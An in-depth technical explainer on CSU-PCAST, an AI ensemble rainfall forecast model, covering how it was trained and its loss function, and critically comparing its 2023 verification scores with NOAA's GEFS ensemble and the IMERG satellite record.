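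CSU-PCAST starts from a single analysis, so its noise has to represent both errors in the starting state and uncertainty in how the weather develops. GEFS allows for errors in the analysis by starting its members from different states. AIFS-CRPS does the same when it makes forecasts, using the varied states of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The network has little chance to learn about errors in the starting state during training. Each training example starts from ERA5 and compares the network's result with ERA5 six hours later, as if both were exact. The network can learn how far the weather tends to stray from the forecast when the starting state is right, but not how wrong a GFS analysis may be. This could be one reason the ensemble is underdispersive, along with the slow growth of small errors in AI models. Running CSU-PCAST from the varied starting states of GEFS would test this idea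 directly.

### What a forecast costs to compute

Thirty members of 60 steps each make 1,800 passes through the network. Xiong and Chen's 15 minutes on three H100 chips amount to 2,700 seconds of chip time, so one pass takes about

2,700 ÷ 1,800 = 1.5 seconds.

The members don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time, though the steps within each member must run in order. With 30 chips, one for each member, the whole forecast would in principle take 90 seconds. On the same three chips, 100 members would take 50 minutes.

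More members would make the estimated probabilities finer, since each would count for one percentage point instead of 3.3. But they wouldn't make the ensemble less underdispersive, because if the network's scenarios cover too narrow a range, drawing more of them only samples that range more precisely.

### Three stages of training

Xiong and Chen trained the network on ERA5 and IMERG data for 1998 to 2018. Sampled four times a day, those 21 years provide about 30,700 weather states. The network has roughly 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That is large for a weather model. AIFS-CRPS has 229 million parameters and GraphCast has 36.7 million. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate, but it needs more memory to train, so the team had to divide the parameters among many chips and store numbers in a 16-bit format.

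Training had three stages, and in each the team froze part of the network, which means that its parameters could not change.

| Stage | What the network learns | Frozen | Length of each training forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 57 weather variables | Rain branch | One step (6 hours) |
| 2 | The 57 weather variables, from its own earlier forecasts | Rain branch | Up to 8 steps (48 hours) |
| 3 | Rain | Everything except the rain branch | One step (6 hours) |

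The first stage of training consisted of about 27,000 rounds of adjustment and took about 30 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. The version of AIFS-CRPS with the same grid spacing took about seven days on 128 H100s, a newer type of chip, though that figure covers all its training stages.

A network trained only on single steps tends to do badly over many. Its first forecast contains small errors, which become part of the input for the next step, and the network has not been trained on input with such errors. In the second stage, Xiong and Chen therefore ran the network on its own output for up to eight steps and adjusted it to reduce the errors along the way. The adjustments were very small, with a learning rate 3,000 times lower than at the start of the first stage.

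Chen and colleagues, who designed FuXi, note that longer training sequences improved GraphCast's forecasts at long lead times but worsened them at short ones. They therefore trained three networks for FuXi, covering days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15, and ran them in turn. CSU-PCAST uses the same network throughout. Its training sequences end after two days, so for the remaining 13 days of a forecast it repeats a step that it has practised only at the start of a run. The forecast doesn't necessarily fail after day two, since the weather obeys the same physics every day, but errors that build up slowly had little influence on the training.

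In the third stage, the team froze the rest of the model and trained the rain branch to reproduce six-hour totals from IMERG, the satellite record. Rain is patchy and hard to predict, and without the freeze its large errors could have changed the shared features in ways that made the wind and temperature forecasts worse. The team also trained a version on ERA5 rain for comparison.

The freeze also limits what the rain branch can learn. The network learned how to respond to noise earlier, while training to forecast the weather variables. The rain branch can amplify or weaken the differences between members in the features, but it can't change how the noise creates them. The range of rainfall in the ensemble therefore depends partly on training that didn't include rain.

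The rain branch was also not trained over several steps. In the 2025 version, Xiong and Chen argued that one step is enough because rain depends mainly on the current and preceding states, which the other branch supplies. That is reasonable as long as those states are accurate, but the branch was trained on features derived from ERA5, and on day 10 of a real forecast its input features contain ten days of accumulated error. Testing a version with a multi-step rain stage would show whether this matters.

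### Scoring a pair of forecasts

Training needs a formula to score forecasts, and the usual choice, squared error, would teach the network to ignore the noise. Suppose a place has equal chances of getting no rain or 10 mm. A network that minimises squared error will predict 5 mm whatever the noise, because 5 mm has the lowest average penalty. Lang and colleagues compared two AI models from ECMWF and found that the one trained on squared error lost small-scale detail as the forecast went on, while the members of the other, AIFS-CRPS, kept theirs through day 10.

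AIFS-CRPS and CSU-PCAST instead learn from a form of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which judges several members together. For *M* members with rainfall *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an observed amount *y*, the ordinary formula is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The CRPS is the average size of the members' errors minus half the average difference between members. Subtracting the second term makes up for the error that a member must have when the outcome is truly uncertain. A lower score is better. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

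This formula underestimates the average difference between ensemble members, especially in small ensembles. The double sum runs over all *M*² pairs, including each member paired with itself, where the difference is always zero. With two members, two of the four pairs are self-pairs, so the average difference is half what it should be. With 30 members, only one pair in 30 is a self-pair.

To see the effect, imagine a perfect ensemble, whose members are random draws from the same range of possibilities as the real weather. Let *D* be the average difference between two such draws. Since the observation is also a draw, the average error of a member is *D* too. On average the score is then

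D − ½ × ((M − 1)/M) × D = D × (½ + 1/(2M)).

A perfect ensemble scores 0.5*D* with a very large number of members, 0.517*D* with 30 and 0.75*D* with two. The two-member score is 50% worse than the first, although the members are just as good.

Xiong and Chen trained with two members, since each additional one requires another pass through a very large network. For that they needed a score that doesn't penalise small ensembles. The fair CRPS removes the problem by dividing by the number of genuine pairs:

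fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

A perfect ensemble now averages 0.5*D* whatever its size, but this version also has a weakness. Suppose 3 mm of rain falls, and one of two members forecasts exactly 3 mm and the other 43 mm. The average error is 20 mm and the credit is also 20 mm, so the score is zero, the same as if both members had been right. The second member could have any value without changing the score, so training would not correct it.

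Lang and colleagues point out that exact matches become more likely when a computer rounds numbers to 16 bits. They are also more likely with rain, because the observed amount at most points is zero and a member can easily match it.

Lang and colleagues therefore mixed the two formulas into the almost-fair CRPS, with a weight α that Xiong and Chen also set to 0.95:

afCRPS = 0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × ordinary CRPS.

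For two members, the ordinary formula gives a credit of a quarter of the difference between them, and the fair formula gives half. The mixture gives

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.4875

of the difference. Members of 2 and 6 mm differ by 4 mm, so their credit is 0.4875 × 4 = 1.95 mm. The score then depends on what happens:

| Members | Observed rain | Average error | Credit for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
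| 2 and 6 mm | 3 mm | 2 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 6 mm | 8 mm | 4 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 5 and 5 mm | 3 mm | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When 3 mm falls, the members at 2 and 6 mm have the same average error as the identical members at 5 mm, but a far better score, because the outcome lies between them. When 8 mm falls, both members are too low, and the credit offsets less than half of the error. In the earlier case of 3 and 43 mm, the almost-fair score is 20 − 19.5 = 0.5 instead of zero. This small penalty is enough to push the stray member back towards the observation.

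The network computes each member separately from its own noise, so it can't consistently pair a very low member with a very high one. Such pairs would score well under the formula because the outcome would nearly always fall between them. Members of 0 and 100 mm, for example, would score only 1.25 when 3 mm falls. But if each member had an even chance of being 0 or 100 mm, both would be 100 mm a quarter of the time, with a score of 97, and the average score would be about 26.

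How much the choice of formula matters for spread shows in a simple case. Let the rain at some place be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 mm, and compare three networks with two members each. One draws its members from the full range, one draws them from the middle half, and one always predicts 5 mm. Their average scores are:

| Members drawn from | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost-fair CRPS |
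|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 mm | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.71 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 mm | 2.29 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| Always 5 mm | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Under the ordinary formula, the network that covers only half of the true range scores best, and the one that covers all of it scores no better than one with no spread. Training on that score with two members would therefore produce an underdispersive ensemble. Under the almost-fair formula, the best range in this example is 97.5% of the true one. That shortfall is too small to explain why CSU-PCAST is underdispersive, so the cause is probably something else, such as the single starting state or the frozen noise response.

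The formula scores every grid point separately, which is a limitation for anyone who adds up rain over a catchment. If two members swapped their values at half of the points, the score would stay the same, although both maps might now mix pieces of two different storms. For the weather variables, the second stage of training discourages such mixing, because an incoherent state leads to bad forecasts at later steps. The model never takes the rain maps as input, so they lack that check. They hold together because the rain branch computes them from coherent weather features.

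In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) address this limitation by applying the almost-fair CRPS at several spatial scales. They tested this on AIFS-CRPS with a quarter-degree grid, the same spacing as CSU-PCAST's. Xiong and Chen cite the paper but apply the score only at single points. Their rain maps are smoother than the satellite record, which they partly attribute to training that favours a low average error.

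### The term that the revision dropped

The 2025 version of the manuscript described an additional formula for the rain stage, which the 2026 revision does not use. It compared logarithms of rainfall, after adding 1 mm so that dry points cause no trouble:

error = w × (log(1 + forecast) − log(1 + observed))².

The logarithm measures each error relative to the amount of rain. A forecast of 1 mm when 3 mm falls and a forecast of 10 mm when 21 mm falls both give a squared difference of logarithms of 0.48, because in each case 1 plus the forecast is half of 1 plus the observed amount. Plain squared errors would be 4 and 121, so a few downpours would dominate the training. The weight *w* restored some emphasis on heavy rain. It was 1 for observed amounts below 5 mm, 2 from 5 to 10 mm and 3 above that, so the first error stays at 0.48 and the second rises to 1.44.

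Like any squared error, this term scores each member separately and gives no credit for spread. In the 2025 text, it seems to be the only term that trained the rain branch, because the formula applies the CRPS only to the weather variables, whose part of the network was frozen at that stage. This may be a notation error, but if the formula is accurate, the earlier model's training did little to encourage varied rainfall.

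### Further training on GFS analyses

CSU-PCAST learns from ERA5 but starts its forecasts from GFS analyses. The two differ systematically because they come from different physics models and blend in observations differently. If GFS analyses are slightly moister than ERA5 over some ocean, for example, the network will treat the difference as real moisture and may forecast extra rain.

Xiong and Chen tried training the network further on GFS data after the rain stage to help it adapt, but this did not improve its scores, so they kept the model trained only on ERA5. They compared the two models using the critical success index, which divides hits (correctly forecast events) by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The models scored about the same for thresholds from 0.1 to 5 mm in six hours. At 10 and 20 mm, the model with the extra training did worse, and its scores fell towards zero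 faster.

The researchers suggest that training directly on GFS data may introduce new biases that limit the model's ability to capture heavy rain, but the experiment doesn't identify those biases. It shows that this attempt to remove the mismatch between ERA5 and GFS made heavy-rain forecasts worse, though the mismatch itself could still be harmful.

Other groups have had better results with the same remedy. NOAA's weather service adapted GraphCast to its own analyses, which come from GFS's Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS). According to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, the extra training improved the model, particularly when its forecasts started from GFS data. *AIFS-CRPS* describes a similar final stage on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic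 analysis* (2024) reports that further training on analyses from Canada's weather service improved GraphCast.

Differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. GraphCast and AIFS-CRPS are general weather models, and an adapted model can improve its forecasts of wind, temperature and pressure without getting better at heavy rain. The training target may also matter. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes NOAA's method, in which GraphCast always received GDAS analyses as input but was trained to match several records, including ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. A network trained this way can learn to correct flaws in its starting data, whereas one trained to match GFS may reproduce them.

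The short record is another possible cause. The current version of GFS has been in operation only since March 2021, and Tabas and colleagues had less than two years of its analyses for training and validation. Heavy rain is rare at any one place, so a short record contains few examples of it. The Canadian paper warns that a model trained further on a limited period may forget kinds of weather that occur only in the longer record. In its control experiment, GraphCast received the same further training on ERA5 data instead of Canadian analyses. A similar control for CSU-PCAST, with extra training on a few recent years of ERA5, would separate the two explanations. If the scores for heavy rain also worsened, the short record would be the cause. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be the GFS data.

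## A year of global forecasts scored against satellite rainfall

The main test of CSU-PCAST covers all of 2023, a year outside its training data. Xiong and Chen started a forecast every six hours, for a total of 1,460. For each one, they compared 30 CSU-PCAST members with 30 GEFS members started at the same time, and scored both against the six-hour rainfall totals in IMERG.

CSU-PCAST and GEFS are compared on fairly equal terms. Both ensembles have the same number of members, which matters because a small ensemble gets a worse CRPS than a large one of the same quality. Both also start from the US weather service's estimates of the atmosphere, so neither benefits from better observations. Scoring them against IMERG is less neutral, because only CSU-PCAST was trained to reproduce it.

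The 1,460 forecasts provide less independent evidence than 1,460 unrelated forecasts would. Any six-hour period in the middle of the year falls within 60 successive forecasts, so one unusual storm affects many scores. A single year also includes only one example of how slow patterns such as El Niño can develop.

The GEFS forecasts have no statistical correction and come on a half-degree grid. Xiong and Chen interpolated them to match the quarter-degree grid of CSU-PCAST. If GEFS has 10 mm at one point and none at the next, the new point halfway between them gets 5 mm. Interpolation spreads light rain over a wider area and lowers some peaks, and both effects could make GEFS look worse than it is.

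GEFS also produces output on a quarter-degree grid, according to *Improving ensemble extreme precipitation forecasts using generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Xiong and Chen found that interpolation had little effect for lead times up to ten days. Over that range at least, the differences in score come from the forecasts, not the change of grid.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some scores need a yes-or-no forecast, so Xiong and Chen use thresholds of 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 20 mm in six hours. The lowest roughly separates wet from dry, and the highest is equivalent to 80 mm a day. A point counts as a hit if both the forecast and IMERG exceed the threshold, a miss if only IMERG does, and a false alarm if only the forecast does.

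The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. With 30 hits, 20 misses and 25 false alarms, it is 30 ÷ 75 = 0.40. A perfect forecast scores 1. Correct forecasts of dry weather don't count, because otherwise any system could score well by predicting no rain in deserts.

A related measure, the frequency bias, compares how often the forecast has an event with how often the event occurs:

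frequency bias = (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses).

In the same example, the frequency bias is 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1, so the forecast predicts the event 10% more often than it occurred. Frequency bias does not measure accuracy, since a forecast with a bias of 1 can still put every event in the wrong place.

At 0.1 mm, GEFS has a frequency bias of about 2, so it forecasts light rain about twice as often as IMERG records it. Xiong and Chen also show the difference on maps for a forecast that started on 6 July 2023. In the ensemble mean, GEFS has weak rain over wide areas where CSU-PCAST has less, and the CSU-PCAST maps look more like the patchy pattern in IMERG.

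GEFS forecasts light rain too often, which limits its score on the critical success index. Suppose rain falls in 200 periods and an ensemble forecasts it in 400. Even if those 400 include every wet period, the index is 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5. An ensemble that forecast rain in only 200 periods could score 1.

But the same fault raises the index when a forecast has no skill. An ensemble that places its 400 wet periods at random gets about 80 hits, 120 misses and 320 false alarms, for an index of 0.15. One that places only 200 at random gets about 40 hits, 160 misses and 160 false alarms, for an index of 0.11. Forecasting too much light rain therefore lowers the index in the first days, when forecasts could otherwise score high, and raises it slightly near day 15.

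CSU-PCAST has a higher critical success index than GEFS early in the forecast, but its advantage is close to zero by days 5 to 7. For light rain, some of that decline may come from how the index treats GEFS's excess rather than from a loss of accuracy in CSU-PCAST. The index can't distinguish between these causes, so the other scores matter more for the second week.

### Errors in the amount of rain

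The root-mean-square error measures how far the forecast amounts are from the observed ones. It is the square root of the average squared error across all points, so large errors have a disproportionate effect. Four errors of 2 mm give a root-mean-square error of 2 mm, but one error of 8 mm and three of zero give 4 mm, although the average error is 2 mm in both cases.

CSU-PCAST has the lower root-mean-square error for the first five or six days. After that its error is slightly higher than that of GEFS.

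CSU-PCAST does better on the CRPS, which compares the whole ensemble with the observation, and beats GEFS at every lead time to day 15. Both results can be right because the CRPS grows in proportion to an error, not its square, so small errors at many points count for more.

Suppose 99 of 100 points stay dry and 20 mm falls at the last one. Forecast A has 0.3 mm of drizzle at every dry point and 6 mm at the wet one. Forecast B is correct at the dry points but has 4 mm at the wet one. For single forecasts like these, the CRPS is the average size of the error, which is 0.44 mm for A and 0.16 mm for B. The root-mean-square errors are 1.43 mm for A and 1.60 mm for B. Forecast B has a much better CRPS because it has no drizzle, but a worse root-mean-square error because it is further from the 20 mm that fell at the wet point.

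Like forecast A, GEFS predicts too much light rain. Comparing the two systems' Brier scores at each threshold can show whether this explains CSU-PCAST's CRPS advantage over GEFS in the second week.

### Probabilities at each threshold

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't.

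The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecast's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. Xiong and Chen use GEFS as the reference, so a score of zero means that CSU-PCAST is as good as GEFS. Other papers often use climatology instead, so their Brier skill scores aren't comparable with these.

At 0.1 mm, CSU-PCAST outperforms GEFS for all 15 days. At 5 mm the advantage fades after days 5 to 6, and at 10 and 20 mm the score turns slightly negative at longer lead times. These negative scores are small enough that they might reverse in another year.

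These results help explain the CRPS, which equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. If two members forecast 2 and 6 mm and 3 mm falls, exactly one member exceeds any threshold between 2 and 6 mm. The forecast probability there is 50%, so the Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the observed rain exceeds the threshold. Below 2 mm and above 6 mm, both members are right and the score is zero. The ordinary CRPS is therefore 0.25 × 4 mm = 1 mm, the same as the formula for errors and differences gives.

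An ensemble can therefore have a lower CRPS only if it has lower Brier scores at some thresholds. In the second week, CSU-PCAST scores about the same as GEFS at 5 mm and slightly worse at 10 and 20 mm, so its CRPS advantage must come mostly from amounts below 5 mm.

An advantage in light rain can last 15 days without any knowledge of the weather on day 15. Return to the place where rain falls in 20% of periods, and suppose that neither of two ensembles has any information about which periods will be wet. One has too much drizzle and gives a 40% chance of rain every time. Its average Brier score is

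0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20.

The other has the right frequency and always gives 20%, which scores

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

The second ensemble has a Brier skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.20 = 0.20 relative to the first. This is a large improvement for a forecast that contains only the usual frequency of rain. GEFS has a frequency bias of about 2 at 0.1 mm, so such a forecast could beat it in this way at any lead time.

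The year's results compare as follows:

| Score | CSU-PCAST against GEFS in the first days | At longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | Better | Advantage near zero by days 5 to 7 |
| Root-mean-square error | Better | Slightly worse after days 5 to 6 |
| CRPS | Better | Better to day 15 |
| Brier score, 0.1 mm | Better | Better to day 15 |
| Brier score, 5 mm | Better | Advantage fades after days 5 to 6 |
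| Brier score, 10 and 20 mm | Better at first | Slightly worse |

### Whether the members differ enough

An ensemble can have a good average score and still give a false impression of how certain the forecast is. Forecasters check for this with a rank histogram. They sort the 30 members at a point from driest to wettest and note where the observed amount ranks among them. There are 31 possible positions, including below and above all the members. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the observation should land in each position about 3.2% of the time, and the histogram is flat.

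In a rank histogram, an underdispersive ensemble produces high bars at both ends, and an ensemble that is too wet has an especially high bar at the dry end. *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) shows both faults in the same set of raw rainfall forecasts and describes them as common in raw ensembles. When the observation and several members are all zero, the observation has no single correct rank, so it is usually assigned one of the tied ranks at random.

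The spread-to-error ratio measures the same problem. Spread is the typical distance between the ensemble members and their average, and error is the typical distance between that average and the observed rainfall. In a reliable ensemble the ratio is close to 1. For CSU-PCAST it is 0.7 to 0.8, so the members spread about three quarters as far as they should.

A shortfall of that size can considerably distort the forecast probability of unusual weather. If the possible rainfall amounts followed a bell curve and a flood threshold lay 1.5 standard deviations above the average forecast, the true chance of exceeding it would be 6.7%. An ensemble with only three quarters of the proper spread would place the threshold 2 of its own standard deviations above the average and give a chance of 2.3%. Rainfall doesn't follow a bell curve, so the exact figures will differ, but the ensemble would still understate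 the risk, and an operator who prepares for floods when the risk reaches 5% could fail to prepare.

Other ensembles have similar ratios when scored against IMERG. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, measured the spread of daily rainfall in 94 forecasts from 2024. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.66 on day 1 and never rose above 0.83. AIFS-CRPS, the AI ensemble whose training score Xiong and Chen adopted, started at 0.50 and never rose above 0.77.

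When Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS-CRPS on IMERG rainfall, the ratio rose to 0.83 on day 1 and to more than 0.97 by day 15. Their totals cover 24 hours instead of six, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable with CSU-PCAST's. But the result shows that an AI ensemble trained on satellite rainfall can have nearly enough spread. CSU-PCAST was also trained on IMERG, so its shortfall more likely comes from something particular to its design or training, such as the single starting state or the frozen noise response.

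### Tropics and midlatitudes

Because a global average can hide opposite results in different climates, Xiong and Chen repeated the scoring for the tropics, between 23.5 degrees north and south, and for the midlatitudes, from 23.5 to 60 degrees in both hemispheres. These regions cover about 40% and 47% of the Earth's surface. Much tropical rain comes from short-lived convection, whereas more of the rain in the midlatitudes comes from large weather systems, which are easier to predict.

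CSU-PCAST has the better CRPS in both regions at all lead times. The Brier skill scores follow a broadly similar pattern in both, with the largest and most lasting gains for light rain and smaller gains at higher thresholds. In the tropics, CSU-PCAST stays ahead at 1 mm, is about level at 5 mm at longer lead times, and falls slightly behind at 10 and 20 mm after several days. In the midlatitudes, the skill scores at the heavier thresholds approach zero or drop just below it.

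The regions differ much more on the critical success index. In the midlatitudes, CSU-PCAST has clear gains at all thresholds at short lead times. In the tropics, it is ahead at 0.1 mm at short lead times but falls behind at longer ones. It is generally behind there at 1 mm, and about level or slightly ahead at 10 and 20 mm.

At 1 mm in the tropics, CSU-PCAST gives better probabilities than GEFS but has a lower critical success index. This would be expected if GEFS forecasts such rain too often, because forecasting extra rain raises the index when the forecast can't place showers accurately, but always worsens the Brier score. Xiong and Chen don't offer this explanation. A table of the frequency bias by region and lead time would test it.

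The midlatitude result is the strongest sign that CSU-PCAST places rain better than GEFS. In the first days of the forecast, CSU-PCAST scores better at 0.1, 1, 10 and 20 mm in the midlatitudes, where the position of weather systems largely determines where rain falls. Less drizzle alone would improve the score at 0.1 mm, and perhaps at 1 mm, but not at 10 and 20 mm.

### The weather behind the rain

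CSU-PCAST also forecasts wind, temperature and pressure, and each rain map depends on them. Xiong and Chen compared its forecasts of four of these variables with those from GEFS over the same year, using the average of the 30 members. CSU-PCAST has a lower error for temperature near the ground and surface wind speed at short lead times, and a similar error later. For temperature at 850 hectopascals, it is better at the start and slightly worse towards the end.

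CSU-PCAST does less well on 500-hectopascal geopotential, which shows the large waves in the airflow that steer storms. Its error is larger than that of GEFS over much of the forecast. Xiong and Chen point out that they designed the system for rain and gave it only eight pressure levels, far fewer than a physics-based model uses.

CSU-PCAST forecasts rain better in the first week but forecasts the large-scale flow worse, which suggests that its advantage comes from how it converts weather into rain, not from a better forecast of the weather. That would fit the way its gains fade. On day 2, both systems place the storms nearly correctly, so skill depends on predicting how much rain they bring and where. By day 8, the storms' positions are also uncertain, and CSU-PCAST has no advantage.

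Researchers could check this by giving the network the atmospheric states that GEFS forecasts for day 8, if the weather service has kept all the variables, and having it produce rain maps for the next six hours. If those maps scored better than both systems' own maps, the weak point would be the forecast of the large-scale flow. The rain branch could then be added to a physics-based ensemble.

### Why the results changed between versions

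The October 2025 manuscript reports a higher critical success index for CSU-PCAST than for GEFS at every threshold, with the largest gains for moderate to heavy rain at long lead times. It says that for days 10 to 15 in January, GEFS had essentially lost predictability for heavy rain, while CSU-PCAST kept some skill. In the revision, the gains are instead in lighter rain at shorter lead times.

| | October 2025 | June 2026 |
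|---|---|---|
| Test period | January and July 2023 | All of 2023 |
| Forecast starts | 248 | 1,460 |
| Critical success index of | The ensemble mean | Individual members |
| Additional formula in the rain training | Yes | No |
| Clearest gains | Moderate to heavy rain, long lead times | Light rain, first five to seven days |

The first test covered only January and July, so it left out spring and autumn and couldn't represent a full year. But a longer test period alone would be unlikely to shift the advantage from heavy rain to light rain. The change from ensemble means to ensemble members probably mattered more.

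Averaging an ensemble can make a good forecast of heavy rain score worse than a poor one. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm on one of five neighbouring points, each equally likely. In a good ensemble of 30, six members put the storm at each point, so the mean is 4 mm at all five. At a threshold of 10 mm, that mean never scores a hit, and its index is 0. In a poor ensemble, all 30 members put the storm at the same point. The mean there is 20 mm, and the location is right one time in five on average. Five such storms would then give one hit, four misses and four false alarms, for an index of 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11.

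Other ways of scoring the same forecasts lead to different conclusions:

| Score at 10 mm | Members spread over five points | All members at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Critical success index of the mean | 0 | 0.11 |
| Critical success index of the members | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Brier score, added over the five points (lower is better) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The ensemble that is wrongly certain gets the better score when only the mean is scored. The two ensembles score the same when their members are scored one by one, because members of both are right one time in five on average. Only the Brier score favours the ensemble that correctly gives each point a 20% chance.

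The 2025 results at long lead times fit this pattern. By days 10 to 15, GEFS members have drifted far apart, so their mean seldom contains heavy rain and the index falls to zero, even if individual members still have realistic downpours. If CSU-PCAST's members were more alike, their mean would keep heavier rain and sometimes be right by chance. The 2025 manuscript doesn't report the ensemble's spread, so this can't be confirmed, but the model's training formula did little to reward varied rainfall.

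That manuscript's Brier scores, which take account of probabilities, already conflicted with the claim about heavy rain at long range. At 10 and 20 mm, CSU-PCAST was ahead of GEFS up to about days 8 to 10 and then fell slightly behind in both months, although its ensemble mean had the better critical success index over those later days.

Xiong and Chen also changed the model between versions by dropping the additional rain formula, and no experiment separates the effect of that change from the others. An appendix to the revision still reports full-year scores for ensemble means, and CSU-PCAST generally outscores GEFS on them. This suggests that the scoring method explains much of the difference.

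The 2025 version also reported a lower root-mean-square error than GEFS throughout the 15 days, by at most about 5%, with the largest improvement in the first five to seven days. Over the full year, the error at longer lead times was slightly higher than that of GEFS instead of slightly lower.

### The claim of "up to two weeks"

According to the July 2026 notice *Researchers develop AI-driven method to improve forecasts weeks in advance*, the research could improve rainfall forecasts "up to two weeks in advance". This is correct in one sense, because on day 14 CSU-PCAST has a lower CRPS and a lower Brier score at 0.1 mm than GEFS.

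But the 2023 scores don't support what most readers will take the sentence to mean, that they can learn more than before about how much rain to expect in two weeks. For 5 mm or more in six hours, the improvement is mainly confined to the first week, and for 10 and 20 mm the forecasts are slightly worse than those of GEFS in the second. "Up to a week" would be a fair description for amounts that matter to a dam operator. The two-week figure holds only for light rain, which GEFS is known to overpredict.

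Xiong and Chen also do not report a score against climatology, so their results do not show whether the day-14 forecasts are more accurate than a summary of past years' rainfall.

A comparison with climatology needs no new forecasts. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) built a climatological ensemble directly from IMERG. For a forecast starting on 10 March, their method picks random dates between 3 and 17 March in the years 2001 to 2019 and uses the rain that followed each date as one member. Schmitt and colleagues used the same method for their 2024 test. With 30 members drawn by this method, Xiong and Chen could score climatology the same way they scored GEFS.

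How many days ahead a rainfall forecast beats climatology might depend on the score. Yuval and colleagues tested a coarse, 2.8-degree version of NeuralGCM trained on IMERG, using 732 forecasts started in 2020. Its daily rain forecasts beat climatology on the CRPS and root-mean-square error for all 15 days. For the chance of rain above the 95th percentile for the place and season, its Brier score was worse than climatology's after day 7. These ranges don't carry over to CSU-PCAST, because NeuralGCM is a different system and its large grid cells make rain easier to predict.

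A comparison with corrected GEFS forecasts would be just as informative. *Improving ensemble extreme precipitation forecasts using generative artificial intelligence* explains that the weather service made a 30-year archive of past GEFS forecasts for such corrections. A simple correction would use the archive to find the rainfall amount that GEFS exceeds as often as IMERG exceeds 0.1 mm, and treat everything below that amount as dry. In the earlier example of two ensembles without skill, this would lower the wetter one's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16 and eliminate the gap between them.

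With real forecasts, it would probably remove only part. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) reports limited gains from correcting rainfall, mainly in the tropics, and suggests that the raw forecasts were already well calibrated. GEFS has more to correct at 0.1 mm, so it could gain more there. But a drizzle cut-off wouldn't change how often GEFS forecasts exceed 10 or 20 mm, so CSU-PCAST would keep its early lead in the midlatitudes at those thresholds.

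## Does the result depend on which rainfall record is used?

Xiong and Chen trained CSU-PCAST on IMERG rainfall data and then scored it against the same record. GEFS was not fitted to IMERG, so if IMERG differs consistently from real rainfall, the difference favors CSU-PCAST over GEFS.

Suppose IMERG records 6 mm whenever 10 mm actually falls. A network trained on IMERG learns to forecast 6 mm in that weather, so its error measured against IMERG is zero. A physics-based model that correctly forecasts 10 mm has an error of 4 mm. Random errors in the record don't favor the network in this way, because no network can learn them and they worsen both systems' scores.

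To test how much of CSU-PCAST's lead depends on IMERG, Xiong and Chen tried replacing it with ERA5 rainfall for training and with the US record Stage IV for scoring.

### How satellites estimate rain

NASA builds IMERG mainly from microwave instruments on about 11 satellites. The instruments detect microwave radiation, which raindrops and ice affect inside and below the clouds. NASA converts each satellite's readings into rainfall on a half-hourly grid and calibrates the satellites against one that also carries a radar. *A Diagnosis of Oceanic Precipitation in IMERG-GMI* (Watters, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) traces this process step by step.

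NASA fills the gaps between satellite passes by shifting the observed rain forwards and backwards in time, using the movement of rain and moisture in a weather model or reanalysis. Where microwave readings are sparse, it adds estimates from infrared images, which show only the tops of the clouds. Averaging these estimates lowers the highest rain rates, so NASA then restores a more realistic mix of light and heavy rain. Over land, it also adjusts the monthly totals to match rain gauges, but it doesn't do this over the ocean, where about 78% of the world's precipitation falls.

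Watters and colleagues checked the result at sea with 32 radars on coasts and islands, using data from June 2014 to September 2021:

| Ocean region | Radar-detected rain that IMERG also shows | IMERG rain that the radar does not show | Average error in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| High latitudes | 69% | 16% | +50% |
| Midlatitudes | 77% | 21% | +10% |
| Tropics | 67% | 21% | −41% |

The error in amount is calculated only where IMERG and the radar both recorded rain. In the tropics, it is about as large as in the example of 6 and 10 mm. Watters and colleagues attribute this partly to showers smaller than the area the microwave instrument measures at once. At high latitudes, the microwave estimates start 22% too high. Calibration raises the error to 43%, and the step that restores the peaks raises it to 50%.

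These figures probably overstate IMERG's accuracy, because the comparison used only moments when its best microwave instrument was overhead. But they describe snapshots, and adding up rain over six hours cancels some of the random error, though not the systematic error.

Xiong and Chen used version 7 of IMERG. NASA's *IMERG V07 Release Notes* (2024) report that it detects rain better than version 6 and has smaller systematic and random errors. Watters and colleagues found that version 6 overestimated precipitation by 143% over high-latitude oceans.

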